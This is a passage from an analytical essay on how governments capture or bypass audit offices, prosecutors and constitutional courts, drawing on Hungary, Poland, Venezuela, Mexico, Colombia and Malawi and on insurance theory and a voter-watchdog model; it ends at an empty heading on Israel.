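Hungary's audit office confirmed its first fine against the opposition party Jobbik three months before the 2018 parliamentary election. The second fine came a few months before the European Parliament election, and Dunai (2019) reported that it had pushed Jobbik close to insolvency. XpatLoop's *Hungarian Opposition Parties Decry Audit Office Fines* (2019) reported that the party's leader said paying would practically rule out a campaign, and that a party congress was due to discuss dissolving the party. Jobbik survived and ran in the European election.

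The billboard finding probably had some basis. Jobbik said it had paid 54 million forints for 2,468 large billboards and 300 small ones. The Orange Files' *Legislative Amendments on Outdoor Political Advertising* cites an estimate by Népszava, an opposition newspaper, that this was less than a third of the market price, which would mean a discount of at least 108 million forints. The auditors estimated the discount at three times that amount, which implies that Jobbik paid only about 14 per cent of the market price, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same advertising.

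The stronger complaint is that the audit office enforced the rules selectively. According to Daily News Hungary's *Jobbik to turn to Strasbourg court over state auditor fine*, Jobbik said that Fidesz had rented billboards on even better terms and that the auditors had found nothing wrong. The Budapest Business Journal reported that the office also fined other opposition parties but carried out no such investigations of the governing parties. These accounts differ on whether the auditors ever looked at Fidesz's finances. Comparing the two parties' billboard contracts would do much to settle the matter, but the audit office was the body with the power to demand them.

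Jobbik also said the auditors had stopped it from submitting data before the deadline, accused it of hiding the data, and then refused to accept the documents on paper. This is only Jobbik's account, and no Hungarian court tested it, because the law does not let parties challenge the office's findings in court. A right of appeal would be a useful safeguard because judges can review a penalty against the opposition, even though they can't easily make an auditor investigate the government.

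Domokos's successor, László Windisch, got a 12-year term from Orbán's two-thirds majority in 2022 and has refused to resign. When Prime Minister Péter Magyar announced a full review of the office in July 2026, the office replied that it audits the government, not the other way round (Czinkóczi, 2026, *Windisch László normálisnak tartja, hogy vitája van a kormánnyal, nem tervez lemondani*). It also objected that the review came while it was auditing Tisza's campaign finances.

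The office is right about the principle regardless of its record, which is more mixed under Windisch. Magyar accuses the office of assisting in illegal party funding and in the looting of foundations set up by the central bank. Népszava's *Windisch László levélben fordul Baka Andráshoz* (2026) quotes Windisch's reply that his own staff exposed the foundations scandal and filed a criminal complaint in January 2025, when Orbán was still in power. The quarrel also has a personal side, because Windisch is the partner of Magyar's former wife.

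According to Tóth-Szenesi (2026), in *„A miniszterelnök nem mond igazat”*, Windisch complained to parliament in November that prosecutors were not helping with one part of the campaign audit, which is due by 12 April 2027. He also said that a ministry would not give information about documents it had allegedly shredded.

The head of the audit office can also ask a court to remove the head of another watchdog, the Integrity Authority, which Hungary created to fight corruption after the EU froze some of the country's funds. Prosecutors charged the authority's president, Ferenc Biró, with abuse of office and forgery in June 2026. Windisch, who heads the audit office, sued to remove him that month (Népszava, *Windisch László kezdeményezte Biró Ferenc leváltását*, 2026). Biró calls the case trumped up. A court rejected the suit because Windisch had filed it too late, and he has appealed (Grica,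 *Windisch László fellebbezett, hogy elmozdítsa Biró Ferencet az Integritás Hatóság éléről*, 2026). Whatever the merits of the charges, this power lets a government that controls one watchdog put pressure on another.

### Péter Polt and the prosecution service

Auditors, police and anti-corruption bodies can all uncover a crime, but prosecutors normally decide whether it reaches court. Péter Polt, who stood for parliament as a Fidesz candidate in 1994, led Hungary's prosecution service from 2000 to 2006 and again from 2010 to 2025. He then moved to the Constitutional Court, which he has since left.

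Krim describes Polt as a "gatekeeper" who kept any case that threatened government leaders out of court. The best-known example concerns Elios, a street-lighting company that Orbán's son-in-law had once partly owned. In 2018 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, reported serious irregularities in the company's contracts and recommended recovering more than €40 million. OLAF can only investigate and recommend, much like an audit office. Hungarian police closed their own investigation later that year, saying they had found no crime. The government then withdrew the projects from EU funding, so Hungarian taxpayers paid for them.

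Polt's office replied to such criticism that it brought charges after OLAF recommendations more often than the EU average. It also charged Pál Völner, a deputy justice minister, with taking bribes, so Krim's "any case" is an overstatement. The comparison with the EU average is a weaker defence, because it counts a farmer's false subsidy claim the same as a contract won by a company close to the prime minister's family.

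Under pressure from the EU, Hungary passed a law in 2022 that lets people ask a judge to review a decision to drop a corruption case and, in some circumstances, bring the charge themselves. Some cases can therefore go ahead without the chief prosecutor's support. But private citizens can't search offices or tap phones, so they rely heavily on whatever evidence official investigators collected.

Poland's justice minister controlled prosecutors more openly, because he was also prosecutor general. Bisarya and Rogers point out that he could take prosecutors off a case or transfer them to remote parts of the country.

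### Venezuela's comptroller

The penalties in Hungary cost an opposition party money, but Venezuela's comptroller general, who audits public spending, has kept opposition politicians off the ballot. The law lets the comptroller disqualify people from public office for up to 15 years over financial irregularities, without a criminal conviction. Under the constitution, however, only a final court judgment can suspend political rights.

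By 2008 Venezuela's comptroller had a list of hundreds of people disqualified from public office, including Leopoldo López, a popular opposition mayor who wanted to run for mayor of greater Caracas. That August the Supreme Tribunal upheld the comptroller's power to disqualify people, treating disqualification as an administrative penalty that protects public money. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights disagreed in 2011, holding that only a criminal court could take away López's right to run. The Tribunal declared that judgment unenforceable.

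Many countries bar corrupt officials from office to protect public money, but in Venezuela a single official, the comptroller, could investigate a politician, decide they were guilty and end their candidacy. The timing often suited the government. In 2015 the comptroller barred María Corina Machado for a year for leaving food vouchers off her declaration of assets. In June 2023, when she was the favourite to win the opposition's presidential primary, the comptroller's office said she was barred for 15 years. The Tribunal upheld the ban in January 2024.

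A disqualification can come to light after the vote. In November 2021 the opposition candidate Freddy Superlano was narrowly ahead in the count for governor of Barinas, Hugo Chávez's home state. The Tribunal stopped the count because the comptroller had disqualified him, although the electoral council had let him run. The opposition won the repeat election with another candidate.

This worked only because the electoral council turned the candidates away and the Tribunal rejected their appeals. Moving the power to a criminal court would therefore help only if that court were independent.

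### How Poland's audit chief turned on his party

Law and Justice elected Marian Banaś to run Poland's Supreme Audit Office in August 2019. He seemed a safe choice because he was the party's finance minister. A few weeks later, a television investigation reported that people with criminal connections were renting out rooms by the hour in a building he owned in Kraków. He denied wrongdoing. The party's leaders asked him to resign, but he refused, and prosecutors later sought to charge him over his asset declarations.

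Under Banaś, the office published some of the most damaging reports of the party's time in power. In May 2021 it concluded that the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had no legal basis for ordering preparations for a postal presidential election in 2020. The preparations cost tens of millions of złoty, and the postal vote never took place. Another audit criticised the justice ministry's handling of a fund for victims of crime.

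Banaś had an obvious motive to hurt the government, but that doesn't make the reports wrong. A Warsaw administrative court had already found Morawiecki's order unlawful in 2020, in a case the audit office did not bring.

The party could do little about Banaś because his job protected him. His term was six years, and the Sejm could dismiss him only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction. Prosecutors could not charge him unless the Sejm lifted his immunity, which it did not do while Law and Justice governed. Replacing him also required the Senate's consent, and the opposition had won a slim majority there two months after his election.

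The personal conflict explains why Banaś used this freedom. An audit chief who hopes for a second term or another government post has a reason to stay on good terms with the party. He lost that reason once the party wanted him gone and prosecutors were pursuing him. Threats were also much less effective because the embarrassing story was already public.

Relying on loyalty to control someone with secure tenure is therefore risky, but Banaś is only one case. Domokos and Polt also had long terms, and neither broke with Fidesz. Secure tenure lets the head of a watchdog act independently without giving them a reason to. It also protects a partisan appointee after the government changes. Mucsi (2026), in *A Vidéki prókátor figyelmeztetett, nem lesz egyszerű eltávolítani az Állami Számvevőszék elnökét*, quotes a lawyer's warning that strict dismissal rules will make Windisch hard to remove.

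Banaś also could not make anyone act on his findings. He referred the postal election to prosecutors, but they answered to a justice minister from the same government and charged none of the ministers involved while that government was in office.

### Closing the watchdog

A government that can't control a watchdog may abolish it. South Africa's parliament closed an independent anti-corruption unit inside the prosecution service and gave its work to the police, who answered to a minister. In March 2024 Slovakia abolished its Special Prosecutor's Office, which Krim says was then running more investigations into people close to the governing party than ever before. The scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, cited by Krim, argue that autocrats attack constitutional courts first, then prosecutors, and then bodies that can only criticise. Slovakia's government instead closed the prosecutor's office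 while the constitutional court was still fairly independent.

Mexico's transparency institute, INAI, had more power than an ordinary auditor. Its seven commissioners could order federal bodies to release documents they had refused to give journalists or citizens. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador wanted to close it, and in 2023 it nearly stopped working without any change in the law. He vetoed two new commissioners, and the Senate left the seats empty. By April the institute had only four commissioners, one fewer than it needed to meet. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had faced the same problem. INAI could not decide appeals for almost five months, until the Supreme Court allowed the four to sit.

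In December 2024, under López Obrador's successor and ally Claudia Sheinbaum, Mexico amended its constitution to abolish INAI and several other autonomous bodies. The institute closed in March 2025. A new agency called Transparency for the People took over appeals against federal ministries. It is part of the anti-corruption ministry, whose head the president appoints.

The government argued that INAI was expensive, duplicated the work of a ministry that already policed civil servants, and had failed to stop corruption under earlier presidents. INAI cost about a billion pesos a year, but that was only around one peso in every 9,000 of federal spending, and its replacement costs money too. The duplication argument is better, since both bodies dealt with misconduct by officials. But INAI's main job was to settle disputes between citizens and ministries that wanted to keep documents secret.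 Now, when a ministry refuses a request, the person who hears the appeal works for another member of the same cabinet.

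## What a captured court does for the government

Mexico's government closed a watchdog it disliked, but governments that take over constitutional courts usually keep them open. Castillo-Ortiz argues that the governments of Hungary, Poland and Turkey kept theirs because the courts had become "inverted", meaning that the judges helped the government get around the constitution.

Judges on a captured court can help the government by upholding a law that conflicts with the constitution, refusing to consider a challenge to it, or striking down a valid law left by an earlier government. This changes what the constitution means in practice, although nobody has amended it. Ministers also have less reason to worry about whether their bills are constitutional.

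### Abusive judicial review

*Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) examines the worst constitutional rulings of this kind, in which judges intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy, meaning fair elections and the basic rights and independent institutions they need. A ruling that merely favours one party doesn't count as abusive.

A captured court's help to the government can be weak or strong. In the weak form, judges approve something harmful that politicians have done. In 2017, for example, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld a law that in effect gave pro-government rallies priority over other gatherings. In the strong form, judges remove a democratic protection themselves. Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017 after a five-hour hearing. The party lost all 55 of its seats in the 125-seat parliament, and the ruling party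 won every seat at the next election.

Intent is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Judges may sincerely misread the law, give way in one case to protect the court for later ones, or act out of fear. The vice-president of Burundi's Constitutional Court fled the country in 2015 and said that colleagues had received death threats before the court let the president seek a third term. In Venezuela, some judges may have believed in what they were doing. *Derecho, dominación y hegemonía* (Figueroa García-Herreros, 2019) finds that the Supreme Tribunal developed a legal theory in which law is an instrument of political struggle and the court's job is to help a socialist project succeed.

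Tushnet (2021), reviewing Landau and Dixon's later book, called some of its arguments "mistaken or overstated" but very thought-provoking. Outsiders can judge a ruling's effects more easily than the motives behind it. Motives matter mainly for deciding how to treat the judges, since someone who ruled under a death threat deserves different treatment from a willing partner.

### Why a government keeps the court

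A friendly court can do things that the government doesn't have the votes to do. In late 2016 Hungary's government wanted a constitutional amendment against the EU's plans to resettle asylum seekers, but it had lost its two-thirds majority. The Constitutional Court then claimed the power to review EU measures to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept that Szente says was unknown in Hungarian constitutional law. Parliament added the concept to the constitution in 2018, once the government had its two-thirds majority back.

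The court can also give the government an excuse to act. In June 2017 Poland's Tribunal struck down parts of the law on the National Council of the Judiciary, which helps choose judges, partly because the law treated different levels of the judiciary differently. The government used the ruling to justify ending the Council members' terms early and letting politicians choose their successors.

Court rulings also make a power grab look more lawful. Landau and Dixon point out that foreign governments may hesitate to criticise a court, and that several regional organisations can impose sanctions for an unconstitutional break with democracy.

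These benefits depend on people believing the judges have some independence, so a captured court is more convincing if the government sometimes loses. Hungary's court ruled against the government in some major cases. In Senegal, where people had little trust in the courts, judges appointed by President Abdoulaye Wade let him run for a third term in 2012. Protests followed, and he lost the election.

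### Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal, 2004 to 2025

Hugo Chávez's allies appointed all the judges of the Supreme Tribunal created by the 1999 constitution, but the Tribunal did not always obey him. In August 2002 it found too little evidence to try four senior officers over a failed coup against him. Sobreira reports in *How Courts Die* that Chávez had publicly warned the judges before the ruling that they could lose their posts. In 2004 the Tribunal's electoral chamber sided with the opposition on 876,000 disputed signatures for a recall referendum, but the constitutional chamber, where Chávez had a majority, overruled it.

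In May 2004 the National Assembly passed a law that raised the number of judges from 20 to 32, citing the court's workload. The law also let a simple majority of the Assembly appoint judges or annul an earlier appointment. Human Rights Watch points out that the constitution required a two-thirds vote to impeach a judge; annulling the appointment avoided that requirement.

The Assembly used this power against Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the coup. Two judges of the electoral chamber retired early under similar pressure. In December the Assembly appointed 17 full judges, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela’s Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024). These appointees made up a majority of the enlarged court. Three months later, the Tribunal reversed its decision on the coup.

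For the next decade the Tribunal mostly approved what the government did. In 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional reforms. The government passed many of them as ordinary laws instead, and the Tribunal upheld them.

The Tribunal's role changed after December 2015, when the opposition won 112 of the Assembly's 167 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Several Tribunal judges had retired or resigned together, and the outgoing Assembly quickly named about a dozen replacements before the new members took their seats. The Tribunal's electoral chamber then suspended the election results from the state of Amazonas, which put the two-thirds majority in doubt.

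The Assembly seated the Amazonas deputies anyway. The Tribunal held the Assembly in contempt and ruled that any law it passed while in contempt was void. In January 2017 the Assembly removed the deputies, but the Tribunal annulled the removal because it considered the Assembly still in contempt. Amazonas voters never got a new election, and the dispute over a few seats left the whole Assembly unable to pass valid laws.

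Cepaz (2018), a Venezuelan human rights group, counts 51 rulings against the Assembly in 15 months. Some had nothing to do with contempt:

- In February 2016 the Tribunal held that the president's economic emergency decree stayed in force even though the Assembly had rejected it.
- It struck down an amnesty for political prisoners within four days of receiving the case. It relied on international rules meant to stop military governments from pardoning their own atrocities.
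- It blocked a proposal to shorten the president's term by constitutional amendment.

The Tribunal also used the contempt finding to transfer the Assembly's powers. The constitution requires a national budget, and the Tribunal would not recognise one passed by the Assembly. In late 2016 it called the missing budget a "legislative omission" and let President Nicolás Maduro issue one. It had used the same doctrine in 2014 to appoint the electoral council. The constitution lets the Tribunal declare an omission, set a deadline and give guidelines for correcting it, but does not let it transfer the legislature's work to anyone else.

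In March 2017 the constitutional chamber applied this reasoning to everything the Assembly did. It ruled that while the contempt lasted, "parliamentary powers will be exercised directly by this Chamber" or by a body it chose. The attorney general, until then a government loyalist, denounced the decision. International Commission of Jurists (2017) reports that the Organization of American States called the Tribunal's decisions "an alteration of the constitutional order". The United States later sanctioned the judges.

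The Tribunal withdrew the transfer of powers within days but left the contempt finding in place, so the Assembly still could not pass valid laws. That August a new constituent assembly, elected in a vote the opposition boycotted, took over lawmaking. The Tribunal had lost much of its credibility by then, but the government could still use it to keep the opposition from governing.

Acceso a la Justicia's *Informe anual 2018* reports that the Tribunal played a central part in prosecuting opposition deputies that year. In 2020 it replaced the leaders of three opposition parties before the legislative election. A 2022 reform cut the court from 32 judges back to 20, despite the heavy workload that had supposedly justified the larger number. ALnavío's *El TSJ ralentiza el ritmo de la justicia en Venezuela* reports that, according to critics, the reform also broke the constitution by giving sitting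 judges new 12-year terms. In August 2024 the Tribunal endorsed Maduro's claim to have won re-election, and he began another term in January 2025.

### More than 45,000 decisions

Four Venezuelan lawyers examined how often the government lost at the Tribunal. According to their summary, published by Un Estado de Derecho, they looked at 45,474 decisions from 2005 to 2013 by the three chambers that directly review public authorities (constitutional, political-administrative and electoral). The constitutional chamber issued 20,798 of them. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) reports their main finding, that the Tribunal had never ruled against the government.

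The total overstates the evidence because high courts issue many routine and procedural decisions that don't seriously test their independence. The finding also depends on what counts as a ruling against the government. A court might cancel a small tax bill, for example, without causing the president any trouble. Because the study begins after the 2004 enlargement, it can't show how much the enlargement changed.

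Even so, the absence of defeats is hard to explain by chance. Suppose only 1,000 of the decisions were real contests, and an independent court would have ruled against the government in just 1 per cent of them. The chance of no defeats would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Weak cases could explain some of the government's success, but somebody probably brought a good case in those nine years.

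### Rulings that lifted presidential term limits

Courts in four Latin American countries helped sitting presidents stay in office when the constitution stood in their way.

| Country and year | Source of the limit | The court's argument | What the president did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 2009 | A 1995 amendment | The amendment violated fundamental rights | Daniel Ortega won again in 2011 |
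| Honduras, 2015 | The original 1982 constitution | The ban conflicted with other rights in the constitution and in treaties | Juan Orlando Hernández won a disputed election in 2017 |
| Bolivia, 2017 | The original 2009 constitution | International human rights law overrode the limit | Evo Morales ran in 2019 and resigned after a disputed count |
| El Salvador, 2021 | The original 1983 constitution | The ban applied only to people who had been president in the term before the current one | Nayib Bukele won again in 2024 |

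In each country, the ordinary way to change the rule was unavailable or risky. Ortega lacked the votes in congress for an amendment. The constitutions of Honduras and El Salvador prohibited amendments to their rules on presidential succession. Morales had put the question to a referendum in 2016 and narrowly lost.

The governments had also secured friendly judges. In Nicaragua, Ortega's allies avoided notifying three opposition judges on the six-member chamber and replaced them for the case. The Honduran congress, then led by Hernández, had removed four of the constitutional chamber's five judges in 2012. Four of the seven judges elected to Bolivia's court in 2011 had worked in Morales's administration. Bukele's allies had replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges four months before the ruling.

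There are reasonable arguments for looser term limits. Most parliamentary democracies let a prime minister stay as long as voters and parliament agree, and a lifetime ban on re-election can exclude a popular and competent president. But these are reasons to change the rule openly, which Bolivia's voters had just refused to do. The claim that term limits violate human rights is much weaker. The Venice Commission found no support for it in international law in 2018, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected it in 2021, and Bolivia's constitutional court abandoned it in 2023.

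The same legal argument can do much less damage elsewhere. In 2003 Costa Rica's Supreme Court removed a lifetime ban on former presidents returning to office. But presidents still could not serve two terms in a row, and the government was not weakening other checks at the same time. Landau and Dixon do not consider that ruling abusive. They also think the Honduran case is less clear than the Nicaraguan and Bolivian ones.

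### Poland's Tribunal on abortion and EU law

On 22 October 2020 Poland's Tribunal struck down the provision that allowed abortion when a foetus had a severe and irreversible impairment or an incurable, life-threatening illness. Polish hospitals had performed roughly 1,100 legal abortions the year before, nearly all of them on this ground. Most of the MPs who brought the case belonged to Law and Justice.

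Unlike Ortega, the party needed only an ordinary law to get this result, and it had the majority to pass one. But in 2016 its MPs had voted down a near-total ban after large protests. Using the Tribunal let the party change the law without another vote in parliament. Huge protests still followed, and the government waited three months before publishing the judgment.

The outcome of the 2020 ruling alone is not evidence of capture, because the Tribunal was independent in 1997 when it struck down a law that had allowed abortion for women in difficult living conditions. A stronger objection is that the 2020 bench included judges holding the seats that Law and Justice had filled unlawfully in 2015. In December 2023 the European Court of Human Rights relied on this defect when it ruled for a woman whose hospital appointment for an abortion had been cancelled because of the ruling.

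In July 2021 the Tribunal held that Poland did not have to follow interim orders from the EU's Court of Justice about the organisation of Polish courts. Such an order had reinstated the Supreme Court's judges in 2018. In October, at the request of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki, the Tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaty, as the EU court interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution, including where they let Polish judges question the appointment of other judges.

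Poland's prime minister brought the case himself, and winning it gave his government a reason to disregard judgments it had lost. The government could point out that other national courts also set limits on EU law, and that Poland's own Tribunal had called the constitution supreme in 2005, long before Law and Justice controlled it. Germany's Constitutional Court had refused to accept an EU court ruling in 2020, but that case came from citizens challenging their own government and parliament over the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

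### How researchers measure capture from decisions

Szente proposes three conditions for showing that a constitutional court is politically biased. One political force must be able to shape its membership without anyone else's consent. The court must have become lopsided in a way that legal or professional reasons can't justify. Its rulings must then favour that force in the important cases, though not necessarily in all of them.

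In *Stronger Than They Seem*, an Oxford master's thesis, Sheets (2021) tested this statistically for Hungary and Poland. She looked for dates when the monthly share of rulings against the government shifted, and estimated how changes to the laws on each court affected the results. She also compared the votes and dissents of judges appointed in different ways.

She found "tentative evidence" that the legal changes made rulings against the government less likely in both countries. Judges appointed through more politicised procedures sided with the government more often, which seems to explain at least part of the change. By contrast, most earlier research had found little connection between the formal rules protecting courts and how independently judges behaved.

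But counting wins and losses can miss a lot. Szente shows that Hungary's judges often helped the government without ruling for it. In 2017, parliament passed a law that made it nearly impossible for the Central European University to keep operating in Hungary, and the court delayed the case for years. The university moved to Vienna, the EU court ruled against the law, and in 2021 the Hungarian judges closed their own case as moot, which would not appear as a government win in a simple count.

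Some rulings against the government also change very little. In 2018 the court found that a reform cutting disability pensions had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it did not annul the law. By then the state had finished reclassifying the pensions, and more than 100,000 people got no effective remedy.

Changes in who can bring cases can mislead researchers too. Before 2012, anyone in Hungary could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law, even without a personal stake in it. After that, only the government, a quarter of MPs and a few senior officials could request this kind of review. No opposition party had a quarter of the seats, and the left and the greens could reach that number only by joining the far-right Jobbik in a request. The number of these reviews fell sharply. Citizens could still complain about violations of their own rights, but those complaints mostly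 concerned court judgments rather than new laws.

Opponents may also stop bringing cases to a court where they expect to lose, as Castillo-Ortiz predicts. In 2018 Poland's ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, withdrew a challenge to a surveillance law because the panel included disputed judges.

The table below shows how this can distort the figures if an independent court accepts every strong petition, a captured court accepts half of them, and both reject all weak ones.

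| Situation | Petitions | Strong petitions | Government defeats | Share of cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent court, anyone may petition | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| Independent court, few may petition | 20 | 8 | 8 | 40% |
| Independent court, mostly weak petitions | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Captured court, only strong petitions | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

In the second and third rows, the government loses far fewer cases even though the judges are as independent as before. In the last row, a captured court looks more independent than the original because people bring only their best cases.

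Comparing judges who hear the same case avoids much of this problem. If judges appointed under the new rules vote for the government while colleagues appointed earlier dissent, weak petitions can't explain the difference. The votes of individual judges are therefore more persuasive evidence than the overall share of cases the government loses. But the comparison works only while the court includes both groups, and by 2016 Hungary's governing parties had nominated every judge on the court.

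Another approach is to compare whole countries. Sobreira cites an index of how far courts and judges constrain the executive, produced by V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. Venezuela's score fell from 0.64 in 1998 to 0.32 in 2000 and 0.16 by 2004, so most of the decline came before the enlarged court began work. The index relies on experts, whose opinions of the government may influence their judgments. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) compare Venezuela's judicial independence with that of countries that did not radically change their constitutions, to separate the effect of Chávez's overhaul from wider trends. Such comparisons don't depend on which cases people bring, but they can't show which rulings the government won because it controlled the court.

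## When courts and watchdogs held out

Some courts have ruled against a president and won, and some governments have left a court alone even though they had the votes or the popularity to take it over. The main explanation for this restraint is insurance theory, the idea that politicians tolerate an independent court when they expect to lose office and need its protection.

### Courts as insurance

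A party that loses an election faces a new government that may reverse its policies, rewrite the election rules or prosecute its leaders. An independent court can limit all of this, but it also blocks some of the party's own plans while the party governs. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) cites Mexico, where the long-ruling party gave the courts new powers and guarantees in 1994, reportedly because it feared losing power.

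Suppose an independent court blocks policies worth 10 points to a government, but would prevent 40 points of harm to it if it lost power. If *p* is the government's chance of losing the next election, the court is worth keeping when 40*p* is more than 10, which means *p* is above 25 per cent. A government that feels sure of winning has no reason to keep the court. Fidesz, with two thirds of parliament and a divided opposition in 2010, fits this description well.

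The harm leaders might face after losing office matters as much as their chance of defeat. Epperly and Zeng (2024), in *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*, measured this harm by the share of a country's post-war leaders who were jailed, exiled or killed after leaving office. They combined it with a measure of political competition for 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006, and found that courts were more independent when the combined figure was higher. Courts also help decide whether former leaders go to prison, so cause and effect could run the other way. They therefore used oil production and the fate of leaders in neighbouring countries as indirect measures, and the result held. But oil money might also weaken courts in other ways, so the direction of cause and effect remains uncertain.

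The insurance theory fails when a captured court can help the government win. Suppose holding office is worth 100 points and the election is a toss-up. If the government is defeated, it loses 20 points with an independent court and 40 with a captured one. A government that leaves the court alone can expect 50 − 10 = 40 points. If it captures the court without affecting the election, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30, so an independent court is worth keeping as insurance against defeat. But if friendly judges raise its chance of winning from 50 to 58 per cent, capture brings 58 − 16.8 = 41.2 points and becomes the better choice.

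The protection must also survive the change of government. If there is only an even chance that the next government will leave the court alone, the insurance is worth half as much, and the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent. A government may prefer to rely on loyal judges with long terms, as Fidesz did, but that is also risky. Judges who depend on one government often side with its successor, as the political scientist Gretchen Helmke found in Argentina.

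*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* compares 97 democracies and finds that political competition has opposite effects on judicial independence in strong and weak ones. In a typical advanced democracy, the predicted score for judicial independence rises from about 4 to 7 between the lowest and highest levels of competition. In a weak democracy it falls from about 6 to 2, and in democracies between these two there is no clear effect. The scores rely on expert opinion, and the study compares countries with each other rather than following them over time.

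*Judges and Politicians* similarly argues that weak governments need obedient courts more than strong ones do. In the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 and 2003, for example, politicians interfered with the courts more in Ukraine than in Russia, where elections were less competitive. Researchers disagree about non-democracies. *The "Case" for Independent Courts* (Davis, 2024) argues that autocrats who fear losing power also tolerate independent courts, while *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence* (Gibler, Randazzo and Reid) agrees with earlier work that insurance theory does not explain much until a country democratises. The theory seems a fair guide only to established democracies. It also does not easily explain Poland, where Law and Justice attacked the Constitutional Tribunal despite having only a narrow majority in 2015.

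### Why voters may ignore a true alarm

A watchdog that keeps its independence can still fail if nobody believes it. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer, 2026) describes a model of this problem by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo.

The model has a government, a watchdog and a voter. The voter likes the government's policies but would vote it out if she were sure enough that it was undermining democracy. The government can do something subversive when it gets the chance, do something harmless that looks suspicious, or make a small effort to avoid suspicion. The watchdog detects some of the suspicious acts, investigates them and decides whether to criticise, but its evidence is never conclusive. The voter sees only whether the watchdog criticised, and she knows it may be malicious, meaning it criticises everything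 it detects.

If voters always remove a government that the watchdog criticises, the government avoids anything suspicious unless it is trying to undermine democracy. Criticism is then always correct, so the watchdog's motives don't matter. The remaining danger is that the government tries to undermine democracy and hopes nobody notices. If success would double the value of holding office, the watchdog can deter such attempts only by detecting more than half of them.

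If voters ignore criticism, the government has no reason to avoid acts that look suspicious, and even an honest watchdog often can't tell whether such an act is subversive. If the watchdog demands stronger evidence before it speaks, its criticism becomes more reliable but rarer, so a larger share of the criticism voters hear comes from malicious watchdogs. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect, and a government can use it to excuse what it has done. In the example below, one suspicious act in ten is subversive.

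| Honest watchdog's standard | Subversive acts it criticises | Harmless acts it criticises | Chance that criticism is right, if voters trust the watchdog | Chance that criticism is right, if one watchdog in ten is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 10% | 47% | 32% |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 74% | 34% |
| Very strict | 20% | 0.1% | 96% | 24% |

If voters want to be at least 50 per cent sure before they remove a government they otherwise like, a trusted watchdog can convince them by being strict. Once they suspect that one watchdog in ten is malicious, none of the standards considered here is enough to convince them, and the strictest does worst.

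Criticism of President Nixon over Watergate was effective. In July 1973 only 17 per cent of Americans told pollsters that the press was just out to get him, and he resigned the following year. In December 2000 Thailand's anti-corruption commission found that Thaksin Shinawatra, then campaigning to become prime minister, had failed to declare assets. He called it an honest mistake, and his lawyers called the commission biased. He won the election in January 2001, and later that year the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven.

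The model assumes that the election is fair, that the watchdog can't invent a scandal, and that a government can always avoid suspicion easily. The last two assumptions are optimistic, since a hostile watchdog can find something suspicious in most things a government does. Voters may also have to react before they know what a government intends. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models that case, in which citizens must judge a reform that would make later abuses possible.

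The model suggests that appointing an ally of the government and appointing a critic have different advantages. An ally's accusation is more convincing because the ally has no wish to embarrass the government, but the ally may never make one. Marian Banaś's audits in Poland lost some of this advantage once his quarrel with the party became public. A known critic is more convincing when clearing the government. A panel that included both and published how each member voted would let voters see when the government's allies agreed with an accusation. Gulotty and Luo model only one watchdog, so the panel idea goes beyond what they showed.

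### Colombia, 2010

In 2009 Colombia's Congress called a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third consecutive term. He was very popular and might well have won. On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. It found that the campaign for the referendum had spent about six times the legal limit, and that Congress had changed the question after citizens signed the petition. It also held that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it, partly because a president in office for 12 years would gain too much influence over the people meant to check him.

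The appointment system did most to protect the court. The Senate elects the court's nine judges for single eight-year terms, choosing each from a list of three candidates. The president draws up the lists for only three seats, and two other high courts draw up the rest. The court also had the legal power it needed. The constitution lets it review how Congress adopts amendments, but the judges had developed the wider power to review the content of amendments themselves.

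Uribe said he accepted the decision. The ruling was easy to enforce because it only required officials not to hold a vote. The same court had allowed him a second term in 2005, so he could not easily portray it as an enemy.

### Malawi, 2020

Malawi's judges had a harder task, because their ruling required the authorities to hold a new election. The electoral commission had declared President Peter Mutharika the winner in May 2019, with 38.6 per cent of the vote to Lazarus Chakwera's 35.4. Chakwera and another candidate challenged the result in court, and the evidence included tally sheets that officials had altered with correction fluid. On 3 February 2020 five High Court judges, sitting as a constitutional court, unanimously annulled the result and ordered a new election within 150 days. The Supreme Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the ruling that May.

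The court stayed independent partly because its judges could examine the commission's tally sheets, which Venezuela's electoral council never produced in 2024. The judges also kept their tenure, though only just. That June the government tried to send the chief justice on leave until he retired, but the High Court blocked the move. Before the first ruling, a banker had offered the judges bribes, but they reported him and a court later convicted him.

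The army did much to secure obedience to the ruling. Soldiers had protected protesters in the months before, and they drove the judges to court in armoured vehicles. Mutharika later dismissed the army's commander. He called the ruling unjust, but he appointed a judge to head the electoral commission, which held the election under its new chair on 23 June. Chakwera won with 59 per cent of the vote.

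The comparison of 97 democracies suggests that Malawi would have weak courts, because it is poor and its elections are close. Its courts held out, but a single exception doesn't disprove a pattern that holds on average. Mutharika later benefited from the country's competitive politics when he won back the presidency in 2025.

### Israel since 2023

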